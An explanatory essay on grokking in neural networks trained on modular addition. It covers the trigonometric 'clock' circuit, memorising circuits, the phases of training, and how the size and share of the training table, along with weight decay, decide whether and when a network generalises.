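# How training set size and composition decide whether a network memorises or generalises in grokking

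## Modular addition and the two ways a network can solve it

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples, does poorly on held-out examples through a long stretch of further training, and then begins to generalise to them. The name comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it thoroughly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the effect in *Grokking*, where small networks learning algorithmic tasks went from chance-level to perfect test performance, sometimes well after overfitting. They also found that smaller training sets needed more optimisation before the network generalised. Much of the later work tries to explain how the number and choice of training examples affect whether a network learns a mechanism that works for the whole task or only for those examples.

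### The task and the training curve

Most of this work uses modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The modular addition table lists all p × p pairs with their answers. For p = 7 it has 49 cells, and question marks in the table below show the 12 that are withheld.

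| a ↓ b → | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 5 | 6 | ? |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | ? | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | ? | 5 | 6 | 0 | ? | 2 |
| 4 | ? | 5 | 6 | ? | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | ? | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? |
| 6 | 6 | ? | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 5 |

A network could fit the 37 filled cells by storing each one separately, as a lookup table does, or by computing a + b mod 7. Both methods reach 100% training accuracy, and they differ only in their answers for the cells marked with question marks.

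| Pair | In the training set | Lookup table | Addition rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 3 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 6 + 6 | yes | 5 | 5 |
| 3 + 5 | no | no entry | 1 |
| 2 + 5 | no | no entry | 0 |

A network has to output something for every pair, so when it has no entry for a pair, its answer is more or less arbitrary and is right perhaps one time in seven.

A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into outputs. A memorising circuit gives correct answers on the training examples but does poorly on others, while a generalising circuit computes the rule. The dataset size, D, is the number of distinct training examples (37 here), and the training fraction is the share of the table used for training.

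The standard experiment does the same with a bigger table. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained on a random 30% of them. Their network was a single-layer transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It reads three symbols (a, b and an equals sign), turns each into a list of 128 numbers called an embedding, mixes information between positions with four attention heads, and passes the result through a block of 512 simple units called an MLP. At the equals sign it outputs 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns them into probabilities. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability.

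The optimiser, AdamW, is a variant of gradient descent that comes with weight decay: besides following the gradient, it shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step, 0.1% in this setup. The length of the vector of all the weights is the parameter norm, and weight decay keeps it down. The loss pulls the other way. Once a network gets every training example right, it can always lower its loss further by multiplying all its logits by some factor above 1, a fact that Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, prove in a few lines. Larger logits normally take larger weights. Varma and colleagues write the overall objective as

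loss = (prediction loss on the training set) + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

with α setting the strength of the decay. Training therefore does not stop mattering when training accuracy reaches 100%. The optimiser still has something to gain from any rearrangement of the weights that produces the same logits at a smaller norm, and the circuit-efficiency theory of grokking starts from that observation.

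In Nanda and colleagues' run, training accuracy climbs to 100% almost at once, while test accuracy stays low and test loss stays high for thousands of epochs. (Each update uses the whole training set, so one epoch is one step.) After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rises to nearly 100%. The researchers repeated the run from five random initialisations and saw the same pattern each time, though the timing of the late rise varied.

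### How the generalising circuit adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network computes after it has grokked. The network places the numbers 0 to p − 1 at equal spacings round a circle, so adding b means turning by b steps. The sum wraps around at p automatically because a full turn leads back to the start.

The network does this with sines and cosines at certain frequencies w = 2πk/p, where k is the whole number of times the numbers wind round the circle. We can work through one case by hand with p = 7. The held-out pair a = 3, b = 5 has the answer 8 mod 7 = 1. We start with k = 1, which gives w = 2π/7.

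First, the embedding turns each number into a point on the circle. For a = 3, the cosine and sine of wa are −0.901 and 0.434. For b = 5, the cosine and sine of wb are −0.223 and −0.975.

Next, the attention heads and the MLP multiply these together according to the textbook identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

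With the numbers above, the cosine is 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623 and the sine is 0.782. These are the coordinates of the point for 1, which is the correct answer, reached without looking up the pair (3, 5).

The last layer then compares this point with every candidate answer c, again through an identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The factors cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, so a fixed matrix of weights can do this step. For c = 1 the result is 0.623² + 0.782² = 1, the largest value a cosine can take. For c = 2 it is 0.623.

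Finally, the network adds these cosines over its frequencies to get the logit for c. The table gives the values for 3 + 5 with k = 1 and k = 2.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Logit (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

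With one frequency, the right answer already has the highest logit, but it leads the runners-up by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency widens the gap to 1.60, because the two cosines peak together only at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The combined logits give the right answer a probability of 59%. Multiplying them all by five would raise this to above 99.9%, which is the pull towards larger weights described above.

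The need for several frequencies is even greater when p = 113. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. Further frequencies lower the scores of other wrong answers that still come close. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call the key frequencies. Networks trained from four other random initialisations used different sets of three or four.

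The evidence that the network works this way is strong. A sum of five cosines of the form above accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits across the whole table. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the key frequencies from the logits, the loss rose markedly. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss on the test set fell by 70%, so whatever else remained in the network was slightly harming its predictions. They repeated the analysis for other training fractions, for two-layer transformers and for p = 53 and p = 109, and every network that had generalised under weight decay used some version of the same algorithm.

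Researchers have since disagreed about how general the middle step is. In the "clock" circuit, the network computes the angle for a + b by multiplication, as above. In the "pizza" circuit, it averages the points for a and b. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the summed angle, and later layers can recover the answer from it. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both circuits are versions of one scheme, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. Assuming sinusoidal neurons and randomly chosen frequencies, they prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to keep the correct logit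 well above the others. They model the output as the same sum of cosines however the network computes it, so a test that uses only the logits does not require settling the disagreement.

### What is left over: the memorising circuit

Nothing comparable exists for memorisation, and Varma and colleagues say they do not understand the algorithm behind it. The existence of a memorising circuit is inferred from the network's behaviour early in training, when it is right on its training pairs and poor on the rest. Varma and colleagues note at least two kinds of memorising circuit. A commutative one gives the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a), while a non-commutative one treats them as unrelated. In the small table above, 5 + 3 is a training cell and 3 + 5 is held out, so a commutative lookup would get 3 + 5 right without being able to add. Varma and colleagues set the distinction aside as irrelevant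 to their own analyses.

Since they cannot describe the memorising circuit, they measure it by subtraction. Collect the network's logits for every pair and every candidate answer into one long vector Z. For p = 113 it has 113³ entries, about 1.44 million. An ideal trigonometric circuit can only produce vectors built from the patterns cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), and there are 56 distinct ones, for k = 1 to 56. These patterns are at right angles to one another. Write uₖ for the k-th pattern scaled to length 1. The trigonometric part of the logits is then the projection of Z onto those 56 directions, and the memorising part is the residual:

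T = Σₖ (Z · uₖ) uₖ

M = Z − T

The sum runs over all 56 frequencies because we may not know in advance which ones a given network uses. Calling M "memorisation" relies on Varma and colleagues' explicit hypothesis that only these two families of circuits matter for the loss in modular addition.

They also acknowledge that the split is biased. Both circuits give a high logit to the right answer on the training pairs, so their outputs are correlated, and the projection is likely to include some of the memorising circuit's contribution. T then overstates the generalising circuit and M understates the memorising one. In some of their runs, the memorising part even came out as a large negative number for correct answers on training examples. This makes no sense for a circuit that fits those examples, and they attribute it to the bias.

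Varma and colleagues do not estimate the size of the bias, but an idealised case gives a rough idea of it. Suppose a network is a pure lookup table that outputs a logit of 1 for the right answer on each of its D training pairs and 0 for everything else. The vector of these logits overlaps with all 56 cosine patterns, because each pattern peaks at the right answers. Projecting the vector onto the patterns gives T = (D/p²) × (p − 1)/p at each right answer, which is very nearly the training fraction. With 30% of the table in training, the method would attribute about 0.30 of every correct training logit to a generalising circuit that does not exist, and this share would rise as the training set grew. Real memorising circuits also put logits on wrong answers, so the true figure may well be different. Still, a modest trigonometric part is weak evidence that a network has begun to generalise, and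 comparisons between dataset sizes need particular care.

Another limitation is that Varma and colleagues measure each circuit's strength only by its logit for the correct answer, whereas the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the others. They treat these measurements as rough proxies and use them mainly for exploration.

### From memorising to generalising within one run

Nanda and colleagues then used the key frequencies to trace how the circuit had formed during training, tracking two losses. The restricted loss keeps only the key-frequency components of the network's logits, so it measures how well the generalising circuit performs by itself. The excluded loss removes those components. They computed it on the training set, where it measures how well the network could still fit its examples without the generalising circuit.

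In their main run, the first phase, memorisation, lasted until about epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high, so the network was fitting its training examples without using the frequencies it later relied on.

The second phase, circuit formation, ran from about epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Accuracy stayed flat and the training and test losses barely changed, but the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of squared weights decreased. Over this phase, the network shifted from fitting the training set by memorisation to fitting it with the generalising mechanism.

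Cleanup followed, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The sum of squared weights and the test loss both dropped sharply, while the excluded loss levelled off. So grokking's sudden improvement came after the generalising circuit had formed, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorising one. Until then, the memorising circuit had added noise to a mostly correct answer on held-out pairs. Keeping only the five key frequencies improved accuracy during training, which fits this reading.

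The networks from all five initialisations finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup took different lengths of time in each. The phases are easier to define in hindsight because both measures depend on the key frequencies of the finished network.

Varma and colleagues followed one randomly chosen run, using their own method to split the logits into a trigonometric part and a residual, and got compatible results. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm peaked. Over the next 1,300 steps, both parts of the logits grew while the norm fell, and by step 1,500 the trigonometric part had overtaken the residual. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The bias in the split would make the trigonometric part appear to overtake the residual earlier than it did, so the order of events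 is more reliable than the exact step.

Weight decay seems to drive the change in these networks. When Nanda and colleagues switched it off, the excluded loss never rose and the network never grokked, which suggests that the generalising circuit did not form. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could replace weight decay at some settings, but an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes individual weights towards zero, could not. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, though it is slower and often harder to bring about.

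### A trace in the weights

All of these measurements require knowing the trigonometric algorithm beforehand. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, looked for a trace of the transition in the weight matrices, using effective rank. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these values after they are scaled to add up to 1, and it is roughly the number of directions the matrix effectively uses. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while scaled values of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6.

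One study trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the addition table mod 97 and measured the effective rank of the matrix that carries information into the MLP. The rank fell by 60%, give or take 5 points, in the transformers that grokked, and by 15 to 23% in the seven that memorised and did not grok within 25,000 steps. Both figures are measured from step 4,000, because until then weight decay is still wiping out the random initial weights, which lowers the rank whether or not the network ever generalises.

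The trigonometric circuit would lead us to expect a drop of that kind, because each frequency needs two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. The embeddings in these networks concentrated on about four frequencies, which predicts about eight directions. Mehendale and Chopra found that keeping the top 7.7 directions, on average, preserved 99% of test accuracy. The memorising networks need many more directions than that, whatever method they use.

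Differences in weight decay may confound the comparison between the two groups. Six of the seven networks that only memorised had weaker weight decay, 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 1.0, which might itself leave the rank higher. Only the seventh failed to grok under the same settings as the networks that did. A separate comparison at matched training steps partly addresses this problem. Before their own transitions, the networks that later grokked used as many directions as the seventh network, and afterwards they used far fewer.

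Falling rank does not seem to cause generalisation. All 29 networks that grokked had fitted their training data by step 250, but they reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. The steepest fall in rank came about 900 steps after that on average, whether a network grokked early or late. Mehendale and Chopra also capped the rank from the start of training. Capping the MLP's input matrix at rank 32, well above the 13 directions the finished solution needed, barely changed the average step at which networks grokked, compared with a control that had the same factorised weights and no cap. Tighter caps made grokking later or less reliable, and capping the embedding prevented it in 15 of 20 runs. These results support their description of falling rank as a signature of grokking.

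Even as a sign of grokking, a fall in effective rank is specific to the architecture. In an MLP without attention, trained on the same task with a squared-error loss, effective rank fell by only about 10% in runs that grokked, and most of that drop came long after test accuracy reached 100%. These networks also grokked at nearly the same step with or without weight decay.

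## How the share of the table used for training affects whether and when a network generalises

Most of the runs described so far used 30% of the table, and their long delay before generalising depends on that choice. Nanda and colleagues also trained their one-layer transformer on other fractions of the p = 113 table. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50%, it grokked, and it grokked sooner when it had more pairs. With 60% or more, test loss fell together with training loss, without a delay. All these networks fitted their training pairs at about the same speed.

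Grokking therefore occurs in a middle range of training shares, and a report of "no grokking" can mean either that the network never generalised or that it generalised straight away.

Later experiments cover other networks and moduli. *Exploring Grokking* (Hu, Zhou and Yu, 2024) uses a similar transformer at p = 97. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) uses ordinary training runs at p = 107 as a baseline for experiments in which one network teaches another. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) holds the training fraction at 20% and varies the architecture, optimiser settings and random seed. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) sweeps 384 configurations of an MLP.

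| Study and task | Fraction | Pairs | Training budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, p = 113 | 12% | 1,532 | over 32 million epochs | one hand-picked run generalises fully after about 18 million |
| Nanda and colleagues, p = 113 | 10%, 20% | 1,277; 2,554 | 40,000 epochs | no generalisation |
| Nanda and colleagues, p = 113 | 30–50% | 3,831–6,385 | 40,000 epochs | delayed generalisation |
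| Nanda and colleagues, p = 113 | 60–90% | 7,661–11,492 | 40,000 epochs | immediate generalisation |
| Nanda and colleagues, p = 401 | 5%, 10% | 8,040; 16,080 | as at p = 113 | no generalisation |
| Nanda and colleagues, p = 401 | 20%, 30% | 32,160; 48,240 | as at p = 113 | immediate generalisation |
| Hu and colleagues, p = 97 | 15% | 1,411 | 25,000 epochs | no generalisation |
| Singh and colleagues, p = 107 | 20% | 2,290 | 30,000 iterations | no generalisation |
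| Singh and colleagues, p = 107 | 30% | 3,435 | 15,000 iterations | delayed generalisation with weight decay, none without |
| Manir and Rupa, p = 97, transformer | 20% | 1,882 | 600,000 steps | all five seeds generalise, after 32,000–80,000 steps |
| Manir and Rupa, p = 97, two-layer MLP | 20% | 1,882 | 400,000 steps | four of five seeds generalise, after 22,000–212,000 steps |
| Kataria, MLPs, addition mod 113 and division mod 97 | 30–97% | 2,794–12,386 | 150,000 steps | 297 of 356 completed runs generalise |

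### How steeply the delay grows

Kataria's sweep is the most systematic attempt to turn this dependence into a formula. The networks had two hidden layers, 128, 256 or 512 units wide. They learned either addition mod 113 or division mod 97 (finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b). Kataria trained them on 30%, 50%, 70% or 97% of the table, with four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. After discarding 28 runs that diverged, Kataria took the 297 that reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps and fitted the time they needed:

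T ∝ H^−0.27 × D^−2.04 × η^−0.50 × λ^−0.64

Here H is the width, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. D is measured as the training fraction, which for a given table is proportional to the number of training pairs. Under this formula, doubling the data cuts the time to generalisation by about three quarters, while doubling the width cuts it by only 17%. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance in the logarithm of that time. The exponent for D is fairly stable. It is −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division, and it stays between −1.88 and −2.15 when the required test accuracy varies from 99% down to 85%.

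The exponent is better treated as a description of this sweep than as a law, because it rests on four fractions, none below 30%, and on a single seed for most configurations. When Kataria reran ten configurations with five seeds each, the typical spread in timing was 8% of the mean. Kataria reports 18% in the text as the largest spread, but one configuration in the table averaged 350 steps with a standard deviation of 238, which is 68% of the mean.

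The fit also leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalised when training stopped. If small fractions were over-represented among them, as the other studies would suggest, the true dependence is steeper than the fitted one. Kataria fitted a second model that accounts for the unfinished runs, and its coefficients had the same signs, but we can't infer from that how steep the dependence is.

Another problem is that some of the 297 runs generalised only 100 steps after fitting the training set, while others took over 100,000. The exponent therefore averages over both ordinary fast learning and grokking, as well as over different settings. In a fuller model with interaction terms, data mattered less when weight decay was strong, so no single exponent describes the whole sweep.

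We can test the formula outside its range. It predicts that cutting the training share from 30% of the table to 29% increases the time by a factor of (30/29)^2.04 ≈ 1.07, or about 7%, and that cutting it from 30% to 12% increases the time by a factor of 2.5^2.04, or about 6.5. Nanda and colleagues' transformer took around 10,000 epochs at 30%, so a similar network should need about 65,000 epochs at 12%.

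Varma and colleagues trained such a network with the same architecture, learning rate and weight decay, and it took about 18 million epochs to generalise. That is 1,800 times as long as at 30%, and nearly 300 times the prediction. If the increase is spread evenly over the 18 percentage points, each point of data removed adds about 50% to the time (1.52^18 ≈ 1,800), whereas the formula gives 7% for the first point removed.

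One hand-picked run is weak evidence for a precise rate. Some of the other runs that Varma and colleagues trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs had not generalised at all when training ended, so the typical time at 12% may well be longer. Runs at 20% also suggest that generalisation takes longer than the formula predicts. The formula predicts 23,000 epochs for Nanda and colleagues' transformer at 20%, but it had not generalised by epoch 40,000. At p = 97, Hu and colleagues saw complete generalisation by step 9,100 with 30% of the table, while Manir and Rupa's larger transformers took 32,000 to 80,000 steps with 20%. That is 3.5 to 9 times as long, whereas the formula predicts 2.3 times.

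Varma and colleagues, citing the original curves of Power and colleagues, describe the increase in the time to generalise as super-exponential and list the reason for it among the unsolved puzzles of grokking. That description is compatible with a power law, because under Kataria's formula each further percentage point removed from the training fraction also increases the time by a larger percentage, from 7% at a fraction of 30% to 19% at 12%. However, the increase the formula predicts is far too small.

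The fit may still hold for MLPs trained on 30% to 97% of the table. Kataria tested it in that range by leaving out one fraction at a time and predicting the time to generalise at that fraction from the rest, and half of the predictions came within a factor of about 1.5. Kataria also notes that nobody has measured the exponent for transformers. But I would not expect the formula to predict how long a network needs at small fractions such as 10% or 15% of the table, where it may not generalise at all.

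### Thresholds that depend on when training stops

Many papers report a minimum training fraction for generalisation. Singh and colleagues put it at about 25%, which they call "the critical threshold below which generalization becomes impossible". Their evidence is that a transformer trained on 20% of the p = 107 table had not generalised after 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay.

Manir and Rupa's five transformers show how much such a conclusion depends on how long training runs. They had fewer training pairs than this (1,882 against 2,290), but also a smaller table to learn, and they reached 99% test accuracy at steps 32,000, 36,000, 46,000, 76,000 and 80,000. The table below shows how many had generalised by various possible stopping points.

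| Training stopped at | Networks that had generalised |
|---|---|
| 30,000 steps | 0 of 5 |
| 40,000 steps | 2 of 5 |
| 50,000 steps | 3 of 5 |
| 80,000 steps | 5 of 5 |

Anyone who stopped at 30,000 steps would have concluded that 20% of the table was too little. Singh and colleagues' networks differ in several ways, so we do not know whether they would have generalised with more training. But a run that has not generalised gives only a lower bound on the training time needed, so the reported threshold is the fraction at which that time exceeds the length of the run.

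The steep growth in training time also explains why researchers keep finding thresholds near 25%. If each percentage point removed from the training share increases training time by 50%, training ten times as long lowers the apparent threshold by only five or six points. Researchers who train for tens of thousands of steps will therefore mostly agree on the threshold, but their agreement is weak evidence of what would happen after ten million steps.

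Singh and colleagues attribute the 25% figure partly to Varma and colleagues, but it does not match that group's sweep of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, which is 12% to 16% of the table. Varma and colleagues describe that range as somewhat above their estimate of the critical dataset size, the size at which memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. The critical size therefore concerns where training should end up if it goes on long enough, whereas a deadline of 30,000 iterations tests whether a network generalises within that time.

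A network that fails to generalise may need different hyperparameters rather than more training. Manir and Rupa trained four-layer MLPs on the same 20% of the table under two sets of hyperparameters. With 256 units per layer, none of five seeds generalised in 400,000 steps. With 512 units, three times the learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, all five generalised between steps 42,000 and 56,000. They think the stronger weight decay kept the first group from fitting the training set at all. Final test accuracy alone does not distinguish this failure from that of a network that memorises the training set but never generalises.

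The best activation function also depended on these settings. The networks above used GELU, a smooth activation function. Under the settings where GELU failed every time, the simpler ReLU succeeded in two of five seeds. Under the other settings, both succeeded in all five, but the GELU networks were about four times as fast.

The input encoding may also affect how much of the table a network needs. Hu and colleagues ran the original code of Power and colleagues, which treats numbers and operators as entries in one large vocabulary. At p = 97, test accuracy began to rise only at around 40% of the table. With a simpler encoding, 30% was enough. The original code also uses a two-layer network and trains on small batches, so the two results differ in more than the encoding.

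### Fraction or number of pairs

Training on the same fraction of the table can give different outcomes when the size of the table changes. Nanda and colleagues kept the fraction at 30% and varied p, so the training set ranged from 843 pairs at p = 53 to 48,240 pairs at p = 401. At p = 53, the network never generalised under the standard weight decay of 1, though it grokked when they raised it to 5. At p = 109, it behaved as it did at p = 113. At p = 401, it generalised immediately, and no weight decay between 0.3 and 8 produced a delay. They attributed this to the much larger number of examples, which favours the generalising solution from the start.

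Neither the fraction of the table used for training nor the number of training pairs determines by itself whether a network generalises. A larger table requires more pairs but a smaller fraction of the whole. At p = 401, networks trained on 5% or 10% of the table overfitted at once and never generalised, while 20% was enough for immediate generalisation. The 10% share was too small even though it contained 16,080 pairs, more than the entire p = 113 table.

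These runs allow a rough estimate of how the number of training pairs needed for immediate generalisation grows with p. At p = 113, generalisation changes from delayed to immediate between 50% and 60% of the table, or 6,385 to 7,661 pairs. At p = 401, immediate generalisation begins between 16,080 and 32,160 pairs. The requirement therefore grew by a factor of between 2.1 and 5.0. The factor would be 1 if the network needed a fixed number of pairs, and 12.6, the ratio of the two table sizes, if it needed a fixed fraction of the table. The ratio of the moduli is 3.5, so the results are compatible with a requirement proportional to p, which would mean a constant number of training pairs per row of the table.

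I would not rely heavily on this estimate, because it comes from only two moduli, and the network kept its width of 128 while the number of possible answers more than tripled. It also covers only immediate generalisation. The lower limit at p = 401 is unclear, because the runs at 5% and 10% may have stopped too early, like the 20% runs at p = 113.

### Results from many seeds

Two studies from 2026 ran enough seeds to measure how often a network generalises. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) fine-tuned a transformer with only 11,856 parameters, already trained on a little English text, on arithmetic with single-digit inputs and moduli up to 10. Most of the tasks combine four digits, so their full tables have 10,000 entries each. Ootani counted a run as a success if its test accuracy reached 70% at any point during training, which lasted at most 1,500 epochs. The results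 table gives the number of successful seeds at each training fraction.

| Task | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab + cd) mod 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (ab + cd) mod 9 | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (ab + cd) mod 10 | – | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)(c + d) mod 10 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The success rate rises from zero to one over a narrow range of training set sizes, and this range is higher for larger moduli. The first comparison used only three to five seeds, so Ootani repeated part of it with ten. With 2,000 examples, all ten seeds succeeded at modulus 8 for both kinds of expression, but at modulus 10 four succeeded for the first kind and three for the second. With 3,000 examples, at least nine of ten succeeded in every case. Within the transition range, the number of possible answers, which the modulus sets, therefore made a large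 difference, while the form of the expression made little or none.

Ootani concludes that the threshold depends on the number of answers and not on the size of the table. The ordering by modulus mostly reappeared on a smaller task, (ab + c) mod M, whose table has 1,000 entries, but the threshold fraction was higher. At modulus 10, 30% of the larger table was enough for nine or ten seeds out of ten, while 60% of the smaller one was enough for only three. The same pattern appeared between p = 113 and p = 401, where the larger table required a smaller fraction but more examples. The comparison is rough because the two tasks use different expressions, but it does not support a threshold that is independent of table size.

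These are also not typical cases of grokking, because training accuracy was only slightly ahead of test accuracy. The experiment provides better evidence about whether a network generalises than about how long generalisation is delayed.

Ootani's most useful result for interpreting other studies may be that, close to a threshold, a single run is very weak evidence about the training fraction it used. Ootani trained networks from 300 random seeds on (a + b) mod 10, first with one processor thread and then with four. The number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and hence the rounding errors. This changed the outcome of 49 seeds, although the total number of successes rose only from 74 to 81. Weight decay changed the total more. On the same task, with 80 of the 100 pairs used for training, 20% of seeds succeeded without weight decay, 90% with a weight decay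 of 0.1, and none with 1.0.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether the change becomes sharper as the modulus grows and whether it settles at one training fraction. They used a method from physics that compares systems of different sizes to tell a true phase transition from a gradual change. Their first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten fractions from 15% to 80%, with 50 seeds for each combination. A second covered six primes from 149 to 397 at every whole percentage from 36% to 46%, again with 50 seeds for each combination.

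They did not locate the transition by test accuracy. For each network they took the internal representations of held-out pairs and measured how much of the variation lay in the five strongest directions compared with all the rest. The logarithm of this ratio, m, is high when a few directions dominate, as the trigonometric circuit would lead us to expect. They then combined the values from the 50 seeds into

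U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets stand for averages over seeds. If m is the same in every run, U equals 2/3, and it falls as the runs come to differ more. In physics, a transition shows up as a point where the curves of U for systems of different sizes cross. Bi and colleagues found crossings near a fraction of 0.39 in the first sweep and 0.42 in the second, with no significant drift as p grew.

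The variation between seeds also peaked near the transition, and the peak grew with the prime p. A power law fit this growth better than a curve that levels off, which is evidence against a merely gradual change. However, the comparison uses only one peak per prime and tests only one simple type of levelling-off curve. Bi and colleagues leave open what kind of transition it is.

The crossing at a shared fraction of about 0.4 marks a change in how internal representations are distributed across seeds, not a minimum fraction for generalisation. Transformers at p = 113 regularly grok with 30% of the table. This partly explains the seeming contradiction with the p = 401 runs, which generalised at once with 20%.

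The training schedule may account for more of the difference. Bi and colleagues trained every network for at most 40,000 steps on batches of 512 pairs. At a training fraction of 0.4, this allows about 18,000 passes through the training set at p = 53 but only about 325 at p = 397. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so their networks saw every training pair once per step, whatever the modulus. If the number of passes matters, the larger tables in the finite-size test were at a disadvantage, which could have hidden a threshold that falls as p grows. Repeating the test with equal numbers of passes would help settle the question.

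Such a repeat would also need several training sets for each condition. In the existing sweeps, all 50 seeds at a given prime and fraction used the same training pairs, so the sweeps show how results vary with random initialisation and batch order, but not with the choice of training pairs.

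## Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Many of the thresholds above depend on how long researchers trained their networks. Varma and colleagues asked which circuit a network would end up with if training ran long enough. Their answer depends on circuit efficiency, which is how large a logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm, and their argument has four steps.

1. When two circuits both fit the training set, weight decay shifts the network towards the more efficient one.
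2. A memorising circuit has to change for nearly every new example, so it needs more norm to produce the same logits as the dataset grows.
3. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer on new examples, so its efficiency does not depend on the size of the dataset.
4. Memorising a handful of examples is cheaper than computing the rule. At some larger dataset size, then, the two circuits are equally efficient.

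"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" defines the critical dataset size as the training set size at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. A network that trains for long enough should rely mostly on the generalising circuit if its training set is well above this size, and mostly on the memorising circuit if it is well below.

A difference in efficiency does not by itself explain the delay in grokking, because a network that learned the more efficient circuit first would generalise at once. Varma and colleagues therefore give three conditions for grokking: the task has both a generalising and a memorising circuit, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly.

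### How weight decay selects a solution

A two-weight model from *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the first step. The model computes w₁a + w₂b, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly, but different pairs can give different answers to other sums.

| w₁, w₂ | Output for 1 + 1 | Squared norm | Output for 3 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
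| 2, 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The model fits its example within about ten steps, which brings the prediction loss almost to zero. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of perfect fits to the point with the smallest norm, where the model adds correctly. This takes a few hundred steps, or longer when the weight decay is weaker.

A small norm does not make a solution correct, though. Suppose the intended rule had been to double the first number. The single example fits that rule too, but weight decay would still lead to weights of 1 and 1, which would be wrong. A second example, in which 2 and 1 give 4, would rule those weights out. Weight decay favours solutions that fit the data with a small norm, so it only helps if there are enough data that wrong solutions need larger norms than the correct one.

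Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved a result of this kind for modular addition in *Why Do You Grok?*. Early in training, networks are approximately in the kernel regime, where they combine fixed features rather than learn new ones. In that regime, a network that treats all numbers alike needs at least a constant fraction of the addition table to reach a small error. Two-layer networks with quadratic activations generalise from substantially fewer pairs if they fit the training set with bounded weights. The bound on the weights applies to the largest single weight, whereas weight decay acts on the length of the whole weight vector, so the theorem supports the general idea more than the exact theory of Varma and colleagues.

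### Why memorising becomes less efficient

If we add the held-out pair 6 + 1 to the 37 training cells in the small table for p = 7, a network that uses the addition rule does not need to change, because the rule already gives the right answer, 0. A lookup table, even a commutative one, has to store one more answer, which takes more norm or leaves less for the other entries.

Any network that fits all 38 cells also fits the original 37. For the same logits, the smallest norm needed to fit 38 cells is therefore at least as large as the smallest norm needed to fit 37. Gradient descent may not find the network with the smallest norm, so Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to fall, or at least not to rise, only on average.

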